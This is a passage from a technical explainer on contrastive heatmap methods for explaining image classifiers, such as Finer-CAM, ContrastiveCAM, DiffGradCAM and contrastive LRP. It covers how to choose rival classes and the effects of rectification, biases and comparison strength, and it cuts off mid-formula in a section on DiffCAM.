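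The bottom left cell lowers R's logit by 2 points. That puts P further ahead, so it belongs in the answer to "why P rather than R?" Rectification replaces the −2 with zero, so the cell's value in the contrast map drops from 5 to 3 and the map's total no longer matches the difference between the logits.

Rectifying two class maps before subtracting them leaves the difference at a cell unchanged only if neither class has a negative value there. Otherwise the difference shrinks, but it never changes sign. If both values are negative, it becomes zero. For example, if a cell has −1 for the target and −4 for the rival, the target is ahead by 3 before rectification, but both values are zero afterwards.

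Rescaling does more damage because it can reverse the sign of the difference. Draelos and Carin describe the standard treatment of a Grad-CAM heatmap as rectifying it and then rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose we divide the P map by its largest value, 3, and the Q map by its largest value, 2. The top two cells become 0.67 in the P map and 1 in the Q map, a difference of −0.33. The body now appears to favor Q, although it adds the same amount to both logits.

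Zhang and colleagues compare the two orders visually. Subtracting the finished heatmaps of similar classes from the target's heatmap gave noisy maps, while Finer-CAM, which rectifies only at the end, gave clean backgrounds and highlighted small details. They attribute the difference to the ReLU. The algebra suggests that the ReLU causes the noise indirectly. For one rival and the same comparison strength, rectifying before subtracting can't make any positive cell larger. But it can shrink the peak, and the display then rescales the map so that the peak has full brightness. In the comparison of P with R, the body cells rise from a fifth of the peak to a third, so they look brighter although their values haven't changed. Rescaling each class map separately before subtracting can add further errors.

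If both Grad-CAMs keep their negative values, subtracting one from the other gives exactly the map Finer-CAM computes before its final ReLU. The noisy pictures are therefore not evidence against subtracting maps.

The order of averaging and rectification matters less when each map is already a difference. Zhang and colleagues compared each target with several rivals and averaged the results either before or after rectification. They then masked the most highlighted 5 per cent of pixels and measured how much more the target's probability fell than the rival's. The result was 0.192 when they averaged first and 0.191 when they rectified first. Both methods rectify after the subtraction, so each map already includes the evidence against its rival.

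Even a final rectification changes the map of P against Q from 0, 0, 2, −1 to 0, 0, 2, 0. This hides the background's support for Q and raises the map's total from 1, which is P's lead, to 2. That is acceptable if you only want to find the features that favor the target. To find the parts of the target's photograph that look like the rival, Zhang and colleagues map the reverse comparison, $s_r - s_t$. For a plain difference, the reverse map is the forward map with all its signs changed, so a signed display already contains both.

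### What to do about biases

A bias doesn't depend on the feature maps, so its gradient with respect to them is zero and it doesn't appear in any map built on gradients. Draelos and Carin think it should be left out, because it is the same for every image and can't contribute anything specific to one.

However, a bias can decide which class wins. Suppose Q has a bias of 2. The logits are now 7 for P and 8 for Q, so the network predicts Q, but the map of P minus Q is still 0, 0, 2, −1, with a sum of 1. Someone who saw only the map would conclude that the network predicted P, because the map shows P's lead of 1 from the photograph but omits the bias that outweighs it.

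Printing the bias difference next to the map as a separate number is better than spreading it evenly over the cells. Spreading it would make the sum exact, but it would also subtract 0.5 from each cell, turning the body cells blue even though the body isn't evidence for Q.

An early version of ContrastiveCAM, in Setpal's lecture slides *Crossing Cross-Entropy* (2024), included the biases by writing each logit as the sum of its HiResCAM values plus the class's bias. The later paper by Setpal and Liu assumes a classifier without biases, which simplifies the formulas. But the standard ResNet-50 in the torchvision library has biases, and Setpal and Liu use its weights unmodified as their ImageNet baseline. Contrast maps for that network therefore need to be shown with the difference between the two classes' biases.

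### Grad-CAM or HiResCAM

Setpal and Liu distinguish ContrastiveCAM from DiffGradCAM, which subtracts Grad-CAMs, on the grounds that Grad-CAM lacks the sum property. But the networks in their main experiments have average pooling and one linear layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, and averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, changes nothing. In these networks, a contrast map made from unrectified Grad-CAMs has the same cell values as ContrastiveCAM, and therefore the same sum, apart from a constant factor in some versions of Grad-CAM.

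Setpal and Liu also rely on this agreement. In an appendix, they discuss a ResNet-50 that distinguishes only waterbirds from landbirds. They state that for this task, the Grad-CAMs used by GALS, the rival training method, coincide with their contrast maps.

For a network without pooling, HiResCAM is a safer base than Grad-CAM, whose averaging can misplace the evidence. Subtraction doesn't fix this. Suppose one channel has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the target's weights minus the rival's are 3, −1, 0 and 0 at these positions. HiResCAM gives a contrast map of 6, −2, 0, 0. Grad-CAM averages the weights and gives 1, 1, 0, 0, so the second cell appears to favor the target when it favors the rival.

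A small coding detail can have a similar effect. In torchvision's DenseNets, one more ReLU follows the last layer of the convolutional part, just before the pooling. Where this ReLU outputs zero, the gradient is also zero, so the gradients are no longer the same in every cell. HiResCAM still adds up correctly, because each such cell contributes nothing to the logit, but Grad-CAM does so only if the code takes the feature maps after the ReLU.

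At earlier layers, the two methods usually give different maps, and neither map is guaranteed to add up to the logit. The later filters and ReLUs treat each position differently, so the gradients vary across the grid. HiResCAM keeps this variation but can still miss part of the logit. In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, each logit is locally a linear function of the earlier activations plus a constant that comes from the biases of all the later layers. The map leaves out this constant, which changes from one photograph to another because different ReLUs are active. You can still subtract the maps and display the result, as long as you also report how much of the logit difference the cells don't account for. The same applies to the last convolutional layer of a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

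Setpal and Liu say their method doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers, because attention mixes information from different patches and a patch's position loses its clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless ran their experiments on a transformer, CLIP's image encoder, with a linear classifier on top. Both choices are defensible. The gradient of a logit difference exists for any differentiable network, so Finer-CAM is well defined on a transformer and may highlight useful regions. But without the sum property, its values are not shares of the logit difference, so a cell with a value of 2 hasn't necessarily added 2 points to the target's lead.

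Because LayerCAM discards negative gradients in each cell before it adds up the channels, subtracting two LayerCAMs is not the same as computing one LayerCAM of the logit difference. In the worked example, Q's weight for the wing is −1. An ordinary LayerCAM for Q drops this weight, so subtracting Q's map from P's gives the wing cell a value of 1. If we subtract the logits first, the wing's weight becomes 1 − (−1) = 2 and the cell gets its correct value of 2. Zhang and colleagues subtract the logits first when they apply Finer-CAM to LayerCAM. The background's weight difference is −1, so it still disappears, and the map shows only what favors P.

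### Contrast maps without gradients

To find the weight of channel $k$, Score-CAM multiplies the photograph $x$ by a mask $H_k$, the channel's enlarged feature map. The weight is the target's logit for the masked photograph minus its logit for a blank image $x_0$:

$$\alpha^t_k = s_t(x \circ H_k) - s_t(x_0).$$

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a contrast by subtracting the rival's logit for the masked photograph:

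$$\alpha^{t,r}_k = s_t(x \circ H_k) - \gamma\, s_r(x \circ H_k) - s_t(x_0).$$

A channel now gets a high weight if the regions it reveals raise the target's logit more than the rival's. The method runs the network once per channel, or 2,048 times for the last layer of a ResNet-50. Adding a rival requires no more runs, because each run produces the logits of all classes. The map's cells don't add up to the logit difference, because the weights come from these separate runs rather than from the calculation that produced the prediction.

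The formula subtracts the blank-image logit for the target but not for the rival. If we computed ordinary Score-CAM weights for both classes and subtracted them, we would get an extra term, $+\gamma\, s_r(x_0)$. Leaving it out shifts every channel's weight by the same amount, so the map gains or loses a multiple of the sum of all the feature maps.

This brings back the dependence on a shared shift that subtraction is meant to remove. Suppose a masked photograph gives the target a logit of 5 and the rival a logit of 4, and a blank image gives both a logit of 1. With $\gamma = 1$, subtracting both blank-image logits gives the channel a weight of (5 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 1, while the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. Adding 10 to every class's bias changes no probability and leaves the first weight at 1, but it lowers the second to 15 − 14 − 11 = −10.

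The effect is small if the rival's logit for a blank image is close to zero, and the score-based version did better than plain Score-CAM in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Still, the correction needs no extra run of the classifier, because the run on the blank image that gives $s_t(x_0)$ also gives $s_r(x_0)$.

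## Choosing the rival or rivals

An ImageNet classifier has 999 possible rivals for every prediction, and each gives a different map. In the example with P, Q and R, the two cells that contain only the bird's body were zero when the rival was Q but positive when it was R. Anyone with a specific question should choose the rival themselves. The other rules for choosing a rival are guesses at which comparison a person would find useful.

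### Choosing a single rival

The usual choice of rival is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. Wang and Wang argue that people want to know why a network didn't label an apple pie as bread pudding, not why it didn't label it as Greek salad. The runner-up is also easy to identify, since only the logits are needed.

Zhang and colleagues compared several rivals on photographs of 525 bird species. They measured the relative confidence drop, which is how much more the target's probability falls than the rival's when the most highlighted 5 per cent of pixels are masked.

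| Rival used for the map | Relative confidence drop |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 0.174 |
| Second predicted class | 0.198 |
| Third predicted class | 0.178 |
| Fourth predicted class | 0.174 |
| Top three rivals, averaged | 0.192 |

By this measure, using the fourth class as the rival is no better than using no rival. But the test is biased toward the runner-up, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a map against the runner-up directly optimizes the measure. They prefer the average of three rivals, which did slightly better on another test, the area under the curve of the target's probability as pixels are progressively removed (0.076 against 0.079 for the runner-up, where lower is better). That is weak evidence, because another of their tables gives 0.080 for what appears to be the same average.

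Another candidate is the class whose weights are most similar to the target's. Zhang and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors:

$$S_{t,r} = \frac{w^t \cdot w^r}{\lVert w^t \rVert \, \lVert w^r \rVert}.$$

Choosing the class with the most similar weights gives the same lookalike for every photograph, which is convenient for studying how a network separates two species in general. The runner-up depends on the photograph, so the two rules can disagree. In the toy network, Q's weights have a cosine of 0.65 with R's and 0.55 with P's, so R is Q's lookalike. But for the photograph in the example, R has a logit of 0 and P is the runner-up.

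The cosine also changes when we add the same number to a channel's weight for every class, although the probabilities don't. If we subtract the average of each channel's three toy weights from those weights, Q's cosine becomes −0.28 with R and −0.07 with P, so P becomes the lookalike. The distance $\lVert w^t - w^r \rVert$ stays the same, at 2.2 between Q and P and 2.4 between Q and R.

If we know the correct label for an image the network misclassified, we can use the wrong prediction as the target and the true class as the rival. Positive cells then show evidence for the wrong answer, and negative cells show evidence for the right one. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, describes a photograph of a screwdriver that GoogLeNet labelled "syringe" with probability 0.50, against 0.38 for "screwdriver". The separate Grad-CAM maps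 for the two classes were almost identical. For a similar photograph that the network labelled correctly, contrast maps highlighted the handle as evidence for "screwdriver" and the shaft as evidence for "syringe".

A contrast map may not show a sensible reason for every mistake. Zhang and colleagues show failure cases in which Grad-CAM highlighted large areas outside the object and Finer-CAM did no better. This often happened when the classifier was wrong, and they conclude that the method can't explain such decisions well. But if the network did rely on the background, a map that highlights it is correct.

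Letting the user name the rival suits people who expected a particular answer or need to tell two particular classes apart. For a photograph of a yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, which are also yellow in similar species. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when the rival was the Patagonian Sierra Finch, the head when it was the Canary, and the back when it was the Bananaquit. Averaging the three maps would hide which feature distinguishes the bird from each rival.

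A map against an unlikely rival is valid but may not be interesting. In the map of P against R, most of the wing's contribution came from R's large negative weight for the wing. That map mainly shows why the photograph is not an R, which few people would have doubted.

### When the runner-up is a different object

The runner-up can be a poor rival when a photograph contains several objects. Xie and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. A ResNet-50 gave cello a probability of about 84 per cent and the runner-up, acoustic guitar, 8 per cent. Banjo got 4 per cent, violin 2 per cent and electric guitar less than 1 per cent.

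A map contrasting "cello" with the runner-up, "acoustic guitar", mostly separates the right side of the picture from the left. To learn why the network classified the instrument on the right as a cello, we need to contrast "cello" with "violin", which ranks only fourth.

Xie and colleagues solve this by sorting the classes into confusion clusters, groups of labels that compete for the same object. They first tried grouping classes whose heatmaps overlapped, but found no threshold that worked in every case. They then ran the classifier on its training images and listed the top classes for each one. They treated each list as a short document and each class name as a word, and used hierarchical latent tree analysis, a method for finding topics in text, to group the classes that often occur together.

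The result is a tree of classes, which they cut at its lowest level of groups. In the cello picture, this puts the cello with the violin, and the banjo with the two guitars. The clusters reflect which classes the network confuses, so they can differ from the categories in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet's hierarchy comes. For example, screwdrivers and syringes are close together in the tree but far apart in WordNet. Some clusters contain things that don't look alike, such as computer mice and keyboards, which are grouped because they often appear in the same photograph.

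The method then makes two comparisons. It first contrasts each cluster with the other clusters, which roughly locates the object. It then contrasts each class with the rest of its own cluster, using only the region that supported the cluster in the first step. A cluster $C$ gets a logit of its own:

$$s_C = \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{s_c}.$$

This definition makes the cluster's probability the sum of its members' probabilities, because the exponential of the cluster's logit is the sum of the exponentials of its members' logits. In the cello picture, the bottom of the body favored the cello over the violin, while the middle of the strings favored the violin.

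Xie and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by removing the most highlighted pixels and tracking a score that is high when the target is probable and the other classes in its cluster are not. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under its curve is better. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, the area was 0.0058 with clusters, 0.0072 when each class was contrasted with all the other top classes at once, and 0.0075 with separate maps. The test gives the cluster method an advantage because the score counts only rivals from the target's own cluster, which are exactly the ones that method subtracts.

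They also showed 120 students pairs of heatmaps and asked them to match each heatmap to one of two easily confused labels. Half the students had experience with image models. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Accuracy, experienced students | Accuracy, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maps | 45% | 40% |
| Contrast without clusters | 57% | 51% |
| Contrast with clusters | 83% | 75% |

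The students matched the separate maps no better than chance, which supports the case for contrast. The study is less informative about clusters, because the version without clusters also combined the maps differently, multiplying one map by the inverse of the other instead of subtracting. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that masks random parts of the photograph, so the accuracies may differ for contrast maps built from feature maps.

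### Combining all the rivals

Sometimes the question is why the network chose P rather than anything else. We can then subtract a summary of all the rivals' logits. Piland and colleagues offer three summaries in DiffGradCAM. With $N$ classes, they are

$$\beta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq t} s_c, \qquad \beta_{\max} = \max_{c \neq t} s_c, \qquad \beta_{\text{LSE}} = \log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq t} e^{s_c}\right).$$

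The mean weights all the rivals equally. The maximum uses only the strongest rival, so when the target is the predicted class, it gives the same map as choosing the runner-up. The log-sum-exp lies between them and includes every rival, but gives most weight to those with high logits. When we explain P in the toy network, the mean is 3, the maximum is 6 and the log-sum-exp is about 5.3.

Setpal and Liu instead subtract the average map of all $N$ classes, including the target. This makes no difference to the picture, because

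$$M_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c M_c = \frac{N-1}{N}\left(M_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq t} M_c\right).$$

The right-hand side is the contrast with the mean of the rivals, multiplied by a constant. For ImageNet the constant is 0.999.

Wang and Wang weight each rival by its probability. Their contrast follows from the gradient of the target's probability. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_c} = -p_t\,p_c \quad \text{for } c \neq t.$$

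Write $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the activations. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\nabla s_t - \sum_{c \neq t} p_t\,p_c \nabla s_c = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\nabla s_t - \sum_{c \neq t}\frac{p_c}{1-p_t}\nabla s_c\right].$$

The factor in front of the brackets is the same for every cell and channel, so it changes only the map's overall brightness. The brackets contain the target's gradient minus a weighted average of the rivals' gradients. Each rival's weight, $p_c/(1-p_t)$, is its share of the probability not assigned to the target. The weights sum to one, so a shift common to all the logits cancels, just as it does with a single rival.

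To compute the weighted contrast, we therefore only have to replace the target's logit with its probability in an existing Grad-CAM or HiResCAM program. The log-sum-exp version of DiffGradCAM gives the same map, up to that positive factor and the rectification, because the gradient of $\beta_{\text{LSE}}$ has the same weights:

$$\nabla \beta_{\text{LSE}} = \sum_{c \neq t} \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c' \neq t} e^{s_{c'}}}\nabla s_c = \sum_{c \neq t}\frac{p_c}{1-p_t}\nabla s_c.$$

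The log-sum-exp version is safer for very confident predictions. If $p_t$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ in the target's own term becomes zero, and the map can lose all the evidence for the target.

The summaries give these maps for P:

| Cell | Maximum (P minus Q) | Mean of Q and R | Average of P, Q and R | Probability-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (body) | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.002 |
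| Top right (body) | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.002 |
| Bottom left (body and wing) | 2 | 3.5 | 7/3 | 2.007 |
| Bottom right | −1 | −0.5 | −1/3 | −0.998 |
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 8/3 | 1.015 |

Q has 99.8 per cent of the probability that P didn't get, so the weighted map is almost the same as P minus Q. The body reappears in the mean map because R counts as much as Q there, although the network gave R a probability of less than 0.1 per cent.

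The weighted map differs more from the maximum map when several rivals are plausible. In an example from Wang and Wang, the network gave a bird photograph probabilities of 0.484 for groove-billed ani, 0.251 for fish crow and 0.182 for shiny cowbird. The weights for the crow and the cowbird are about 0.49 and 0.35. The weighted map showed that the bird's head counted more for the cowbird than for the ani. The maximum map compared the ani only with the crow, so it did not show this. The maximum map can also change abruptly when two rivals have nearly equal logits, because a tiny change to the photograph can replace one rival with the other.

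But averaging over several rivals makes both the cells and their sum harder to interpret. A positive cell favors the target over the weighted mixture, but may still favor one particular rival over the target. Leaving biases aside, the cells of the weighted HiResCAM add up to the target's logit minus the weighted average of the rivals' logits. This sum exceeds the target's log-odds, $\log\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$, by the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For P, the log-odds is 0.998 and the excess is only 0.017, but with 999 equally probable rivals the excess would be 6.9.

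### Why the mean changes so little

Piland and colleagues compared their maps with ordinary Grad-CAMs on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They scaled every map from 0 to 1 and measured the mean squared difference. The mean version differed from Grad-CAM by less than 0.001 on all four networks. On the ResNet-50, the difference was 0.0858 for the maximum and 0.0656 for the log-sum-exp. The square roots of these values give a typical pixel difference of less than 0.04 for the mean and about 0.3 for the maximum.

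Piland and colleagues count this as a success, because they want a replacement for Grad-CAM that resists tampering but produces the same-looking maps on an ordinary network. They also argue that the mean is more stable. If the rivals' logits were independent random draws, the largest of 999 would lie up to about 3.7 standard deviations above their mean and would vary far more than the mean. But a photograph's strongest rival is usually the class that looks most like the target, rather than a random one. The mean is stable partly because it gives that class a weight of only 1 in 999.

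Wang and Wang observed the same similarity to Grad-CAM on 200 bird species and counted it as a failure. A map that looks like Grad-CAM adds nothing if the aim is to separate similar classes. They say the similarity arises because positive and negative contributions from different rivals cancel in the sum, and dividing by 199 shrinks what remains.

Training probably contributes to this cancellation. The argument below derives this from known results about training, but their application to contrast maps is not a published finding.

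Suppose a network has average pooling and one linear layer, and let $a_k$ be the average activation of channel $k$ for a training photograph. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to a class's weight is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial w^c_k} = (p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y])\,a_k.$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradients sum to zero over all the classes because the probabilities and the indicators each sum to 1. Each training step therefore raises some classes' weights for a channel and lowers others' by the same total amount, so the sum over the classes doesn't change.

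*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this constraint from the softmax's shift invariance and shows that it conserves the sum of the weights under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Ordinary gradient descent also conserves this particular sum, because every step is a multiple of gradients that add up to zero.

Many networks also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves a general theorem about how weight decay changes conserved quantities. The theorem implies that the sum of the weights shrinks exponentially. The differences between classes don't have to shrink, because the loss keeps pulling the classes apart.

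The average weight is usually small from the start. If the initial weights are independent and random around zero, the average over 1,000 classes is typically about a thirtieth the size of a single weight. Training can then make the individual weights much larger, while their average stays the same or gets smaller. The average class map is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c M_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_c w^c_k\right)A^k_{ij},$$

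so it should be close to zero in every cell, and subtracting it should change little.

Contrasting with the average changes P's map so much in the toy network because the weights don't sum to zero across the classes. If we shift each channel's weights so that they do, the probabilities stay the same and P's ordinary class map becomes 1/3, 1/3, 7/3, −1/3, which is exactly its contrast with the average in the original network. In a two-class network with zero-sum weights, each class map is half the contrast map, so the two show the same pattern.

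The argument doesn't cover networks trained with Adam, a popular method that rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so the steps no longer add up to zero. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities in numerical tests of two-layer linear networks, except when each layer had one unit. The standard training recipe for ConvNeXt, one of the four networks that Piland and colleagues tested, uses a variant of Adam. Yet the mean version for ConvNeXt was just as close to Grad-CAM, so the small initial average and ordinary cancellation must explain much of that closeness.

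Still, the result weakens the shift argument for contrast maps in ordinary networks. In theory, all the class maps could share an arbitrary component, but in these four networks the shared part seems to be small. If so, a single-class map is already close to a contrast with the average class, but it lacks a contrast with the particular classes that are hard to tell from the target.

### How much of the rival to subtract

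With a comparison strength $\gamma$ below 1, Finer-CAM subtracts only part of the rival's logit. We can rewrite the quantity being explained as

$$s_t - \gamma s_r = (1-\gamma)\,s_t + \gamma\,(s_t - s_r).$$

When $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, the map before rectification is therefore a blend of the target's class map and the contrast map. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the map of P against Q is 0.8, 0.8, 2.4, −0.6. The body is visible again because 40 per cent of P's class map remains.

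Zhang and colleagues tested strengths $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 on the 525 bird species. The relative confidence drop increased quickly, peaked at $\gamma = 0.8$ and then decreased slightly. The drop in the target's own probability followed a similar pattern. Based on both measures, they chose $\gamma = 0.6$ and the average of the three most similar classes. They also show maps with $\gamma = 2$, which concentrate even more tightly on small details.

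A peak below 1 doesn't show that a partial subtraction better explains the choice between two classes. Masking a feature that both classes share can also produce a large relative drop, because the target starts with a higher probability and has further to fall. If the target falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the rival from 0.05 to 0.02, the relative drop is 0.37, even though both classes lost probability. The measure may therefore give a higher score to a map that keeps some of the shared body.

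Any value other than 1 also brings back the dependence on a common shift. If every class map gains the same grid $D$, then

$$(M_t + D) - \gamma(M_r + D) = M_t - \gamma M_r + (1-\gamma)D.$$

Suppose we add 5 to all three classes' weights for the toy network's background channel. The probabilities don't change, but the background cell rises from 0 to 5 in the P map and from 1 to 6 in the Q map. The plain difference is still −1. With $\gamma = 0.6$, 40 per cent of the shift remains, so the cell goes from −0.6 to 5 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.4, and the background now appears to favor P. With $\gamma = 2$, the cell falls from −2 to −7.

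This may matter little in a network whose average weights are close to zero, but a person looking at one map can't tell whether the network is of that kind. A shift cancels whenever the coefficients of the logits add up to zero. We can keep some of the object's outline without the unwanted shift by also subtracting the average logit of all the classes, $\bar{s}$:

$$s_t - \gamma s_r - (1-\gamma)\,\bar{s}.$$

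This blends the contrasts with the rival and with the average class. In a network with zero-sum weights, it gives the same map as Finer-CAM.

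## Other ways to compute a contrastive explanation

Researchers made contrastive heatmaps almost a decade before Finer-CAM and ContrastiveCAM appeared. The early methods and several newer ones work without subtracting one class map from another. Some give finer detail, and some show things that two class maps can't, such as why a photograph looks unusual for its class.

### Sending a contrast back through the network

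Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, start with a probability of 1 at the target's output and pass it down through the network. Each unit divides its probability among the units that feed it. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and feeds unit $i$ with weight $w_{ji}$, its share is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j\, w^+_{ji}}{\sum_k a_k\, w^+_{ki}}.$$

Here $w^+$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so units with negative weights receive nothing. The process can stop at any convolutional layer, where adding up the channels gives a heatmap.

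In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant map also covered the zebra. To fix this, Zhang, Lin and colleagues created a "non-elephant" output by reversing the signs of the elephant's weights in the last layer. They subtracted this output's map from the elephant map and set negative values to zero.

The weights of the "non-elephant" come from the elephant alone, so it isn't a rival class. In the toy network with the birds P, Q and R, the body is therefore still the brightest part of Q's final map, although it adds just as much to P's logit as to Q's. Q's weights for the body, wing and background are 2, −1 and 1, and the average activations are 3, 1 and 1. The body therefore gets 6/7 of Q's probability and the background gets 1/7, while the wing gets all of the probability of "non-Q". In the final map, each of the two body cells without a wing gets 2/7 and the background cell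 gets 1/7.

The method can also compare a class with one specific rival. The maps are linear in the starting signal, so we can start with +1 at one class and −1 at the other and still need only one backward pass. For P against Q, the body's contributions cancel, leaving 1/7 for the wing and −1/7 for the background. But the wing actually favors P by 2 points, while the background favors Q by only 1. The method misses half of the wing's effect because it leaves out Q's negative weight.

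Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, distributes the logit instead of a probability, and continues down to the pixels. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computed the shares in most layers with the same formula as excitation backpropagation. They found that LRP gave almost identical maps for a network's top three classes, and even for ten classes picked at random. They attributed this to the ReLUs and pooling layers, which let the signal through at the same positions whichever class it starts from.

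The contrastive version of LRP subtracts a second LRP map from the target's map and sets negative values to zero. The second map can be made by spreading the target's logit evenly over all the other classes and propagating it back from there, or by reversing the sign of the target's weights, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues do. With both methods, the map for "zebra" no longer highlighted the elephants in the image.

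Gu and colleagues also covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the brightest point of each map and measured how far the target's score fell, which tests only that part of the map. On AlexNet, the drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for the contrastive version with the evenly spread logit. On a VGG-16, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.371 to 0.384, and a non-contrastive method called guided backpropagation did better than both, with 0.448.

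They admit that maps for similar classes still look alike. With 1,000 classes, spreading the penalty evenly gives the most similar rival only 1/999 of it. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) instead penalize each class in proportion to its probability, as in the probability-weighted contrast. For P in the toy network, Q then receives almost all of the penalty, whereas it would receive half under an even spread.

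In their examples, this removed the spider almost entirely from the map for "spider web". The method did poorly when the object filled the whole picture or was only a small part of it. Iwana and colleagues suggest that when the object is small, the other classes overwhelm the target.

These methods suit photographs of several different objects when you need finer outlines than a 7 by 7 grid can give. But the pixel values are not shares of the logit difference. In both contrastive versions of LRP that penalize the other classes, the starting signal sums to zero and the propagation rules preserve that total, so the map sums to zero before rectification, no matter how much higher the target's logit is.

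### Using a loss instead of a logit

Prabhushankar and colleagues obtained their spoonbill and flamingo maps by pretending that the rival was the correct label. They computed the cross-entropy loss for that label, took its gradient at the last convolutional layer and used it in place of the logit's gradient in Grad-CAM. If the rival is $r$, differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla(-\log p_r) = \sum_{c \neq r} p_c\,(\nabla s_c - \nabla s_r).$$

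The method contrasts each other class with the rival and averages the results, weighted by each class's probability. When the network is confident, the predicted class gets most of the weight, so the map is nearly the same as a plain difference map. In the toy network, P minus Q gets a weight of 0.73 and R minus Q gets less than 0.001.

The two approaches differ when several classes are plausible, as in Wang and Wang's photograph of an ani. For that photograph, a map of "ani rather than crow" would also contain a good deal of "cowbird rather than crow" unless it came from subtracting the two logits.

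Prabhushankar and colleagues also set the rival equal to the predicted class. The formula then gives the probability-weighted contrast with its sign reversed, so the map shows what keeps the network from being fully confident. In a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network labelled "bull mastiff", the map highlighted the cat.

A loss can also provide the contrast when a network predicts a number and has no rival logit. One network rated the quality of a distorted lighthouse photograph at 0.58. The map for "why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" highlighted the lighthouse, while the map for "rather than 1?" also included the cliff and parts of the sky.

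For a prediction $f$ and an alternative $q$, the gradient of this squared-error loss is $2(f-q)\nabla f$. If the network makes only one prediction, changing $q$ can therefore change the map's brightness and sign but not its pattern. The lighthouse network, however, rates each patch of the picture separately, so a patch rated 0.75 is missing from the map when $q$ is 0.75 and appears when $q$ is 1. This may be why the sky appeared only in the second map.

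### Removing a shared direction

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, choose the rivals from the network's record of mistakes. Using labelled validation images, they find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target and average the gradients of their logits. They then remove from the target's gradient whatever points in the same direction as this average. With $g_t$ for the target's gradient and $\bar g$ for the average, the remainder is

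$$g_t - \kappa\,\bar g, \qquad \kappa = \frac{g_t \cdot \bar g}{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying the remainder by the activations and rectifying the result gives the map. $\kappa$ has the same role as Finer-CAM's comparison strength, but it is computed from the gradients' lengths and the angle between them, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

The result can differ a lot from a plain difference. In the toy network, P's weights for the body, wing and background are 2, 1 and 0. If Q is the only rival, $\kappa$ is 3/6 = 0.5. If the only rival is R, whose weights are 1, −3 and 0, $\kappa$ is −1/10.

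| Cell | P minus Q | CASE, P against Q | P minus R | CASE, P against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (body) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Top right (body) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Bottom left (body and wing) | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Bottom right | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

These are the values before rectification. Against Q, CASE subtracts only half of Q's map, so the body stays visible although it favors neither bird. Against R, $\kappa$ is negative, so CASE adds a little of R's map to P's. This lowers the wing cell from 3 in P's ordinary class map to 2.8, although the wing is the strongest reason for choosing P over R. A negative $\kappa$ should be rare in practice, because classes that a network often confuses tend to have similar weights.

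As with any comparison strength other than 1, the map also depends on shifts that leave the probabilities unchanged.

Williamson and colleagues also checked whether the target's gradient might point in almost the same direction as the average, which would leave almost nothing to display. In 4,774 maps from correctly classified photographs, the remainder was never shorter than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. This rules out practically empty maps, but a remainder only 1 per cent as long as the original gradient would also have passed.

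CASE suits someone who wants the rival classes and the comparison strength set automatically and doesn't mind seeing some of what the classes share. The plain difference is easier to interpret when the question is about one named rival.

### Comparing a photograph with other photographs

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) compares a photograph with a reference group of real images. The paper motivates this with a model that predicts whether students will pass a language test, mostly from their writing scores. One student writes as well as the average student who passes but reads badly, and the model predicts "fail". The gradient points to writing, because the prediction is most sensitive to that score, whereas comparing the student with those who passed points to reading.

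DiffCAM averages each of the photograph's feature maps over the cells, which gives a list of numbers $z$, and does the same for every reference image. It then looks for the combination of channels that best separates the photograph from the group while keeping the group close together. The solution is

$$w = (S + \lambda I)^{-1}(z - \mu),$$

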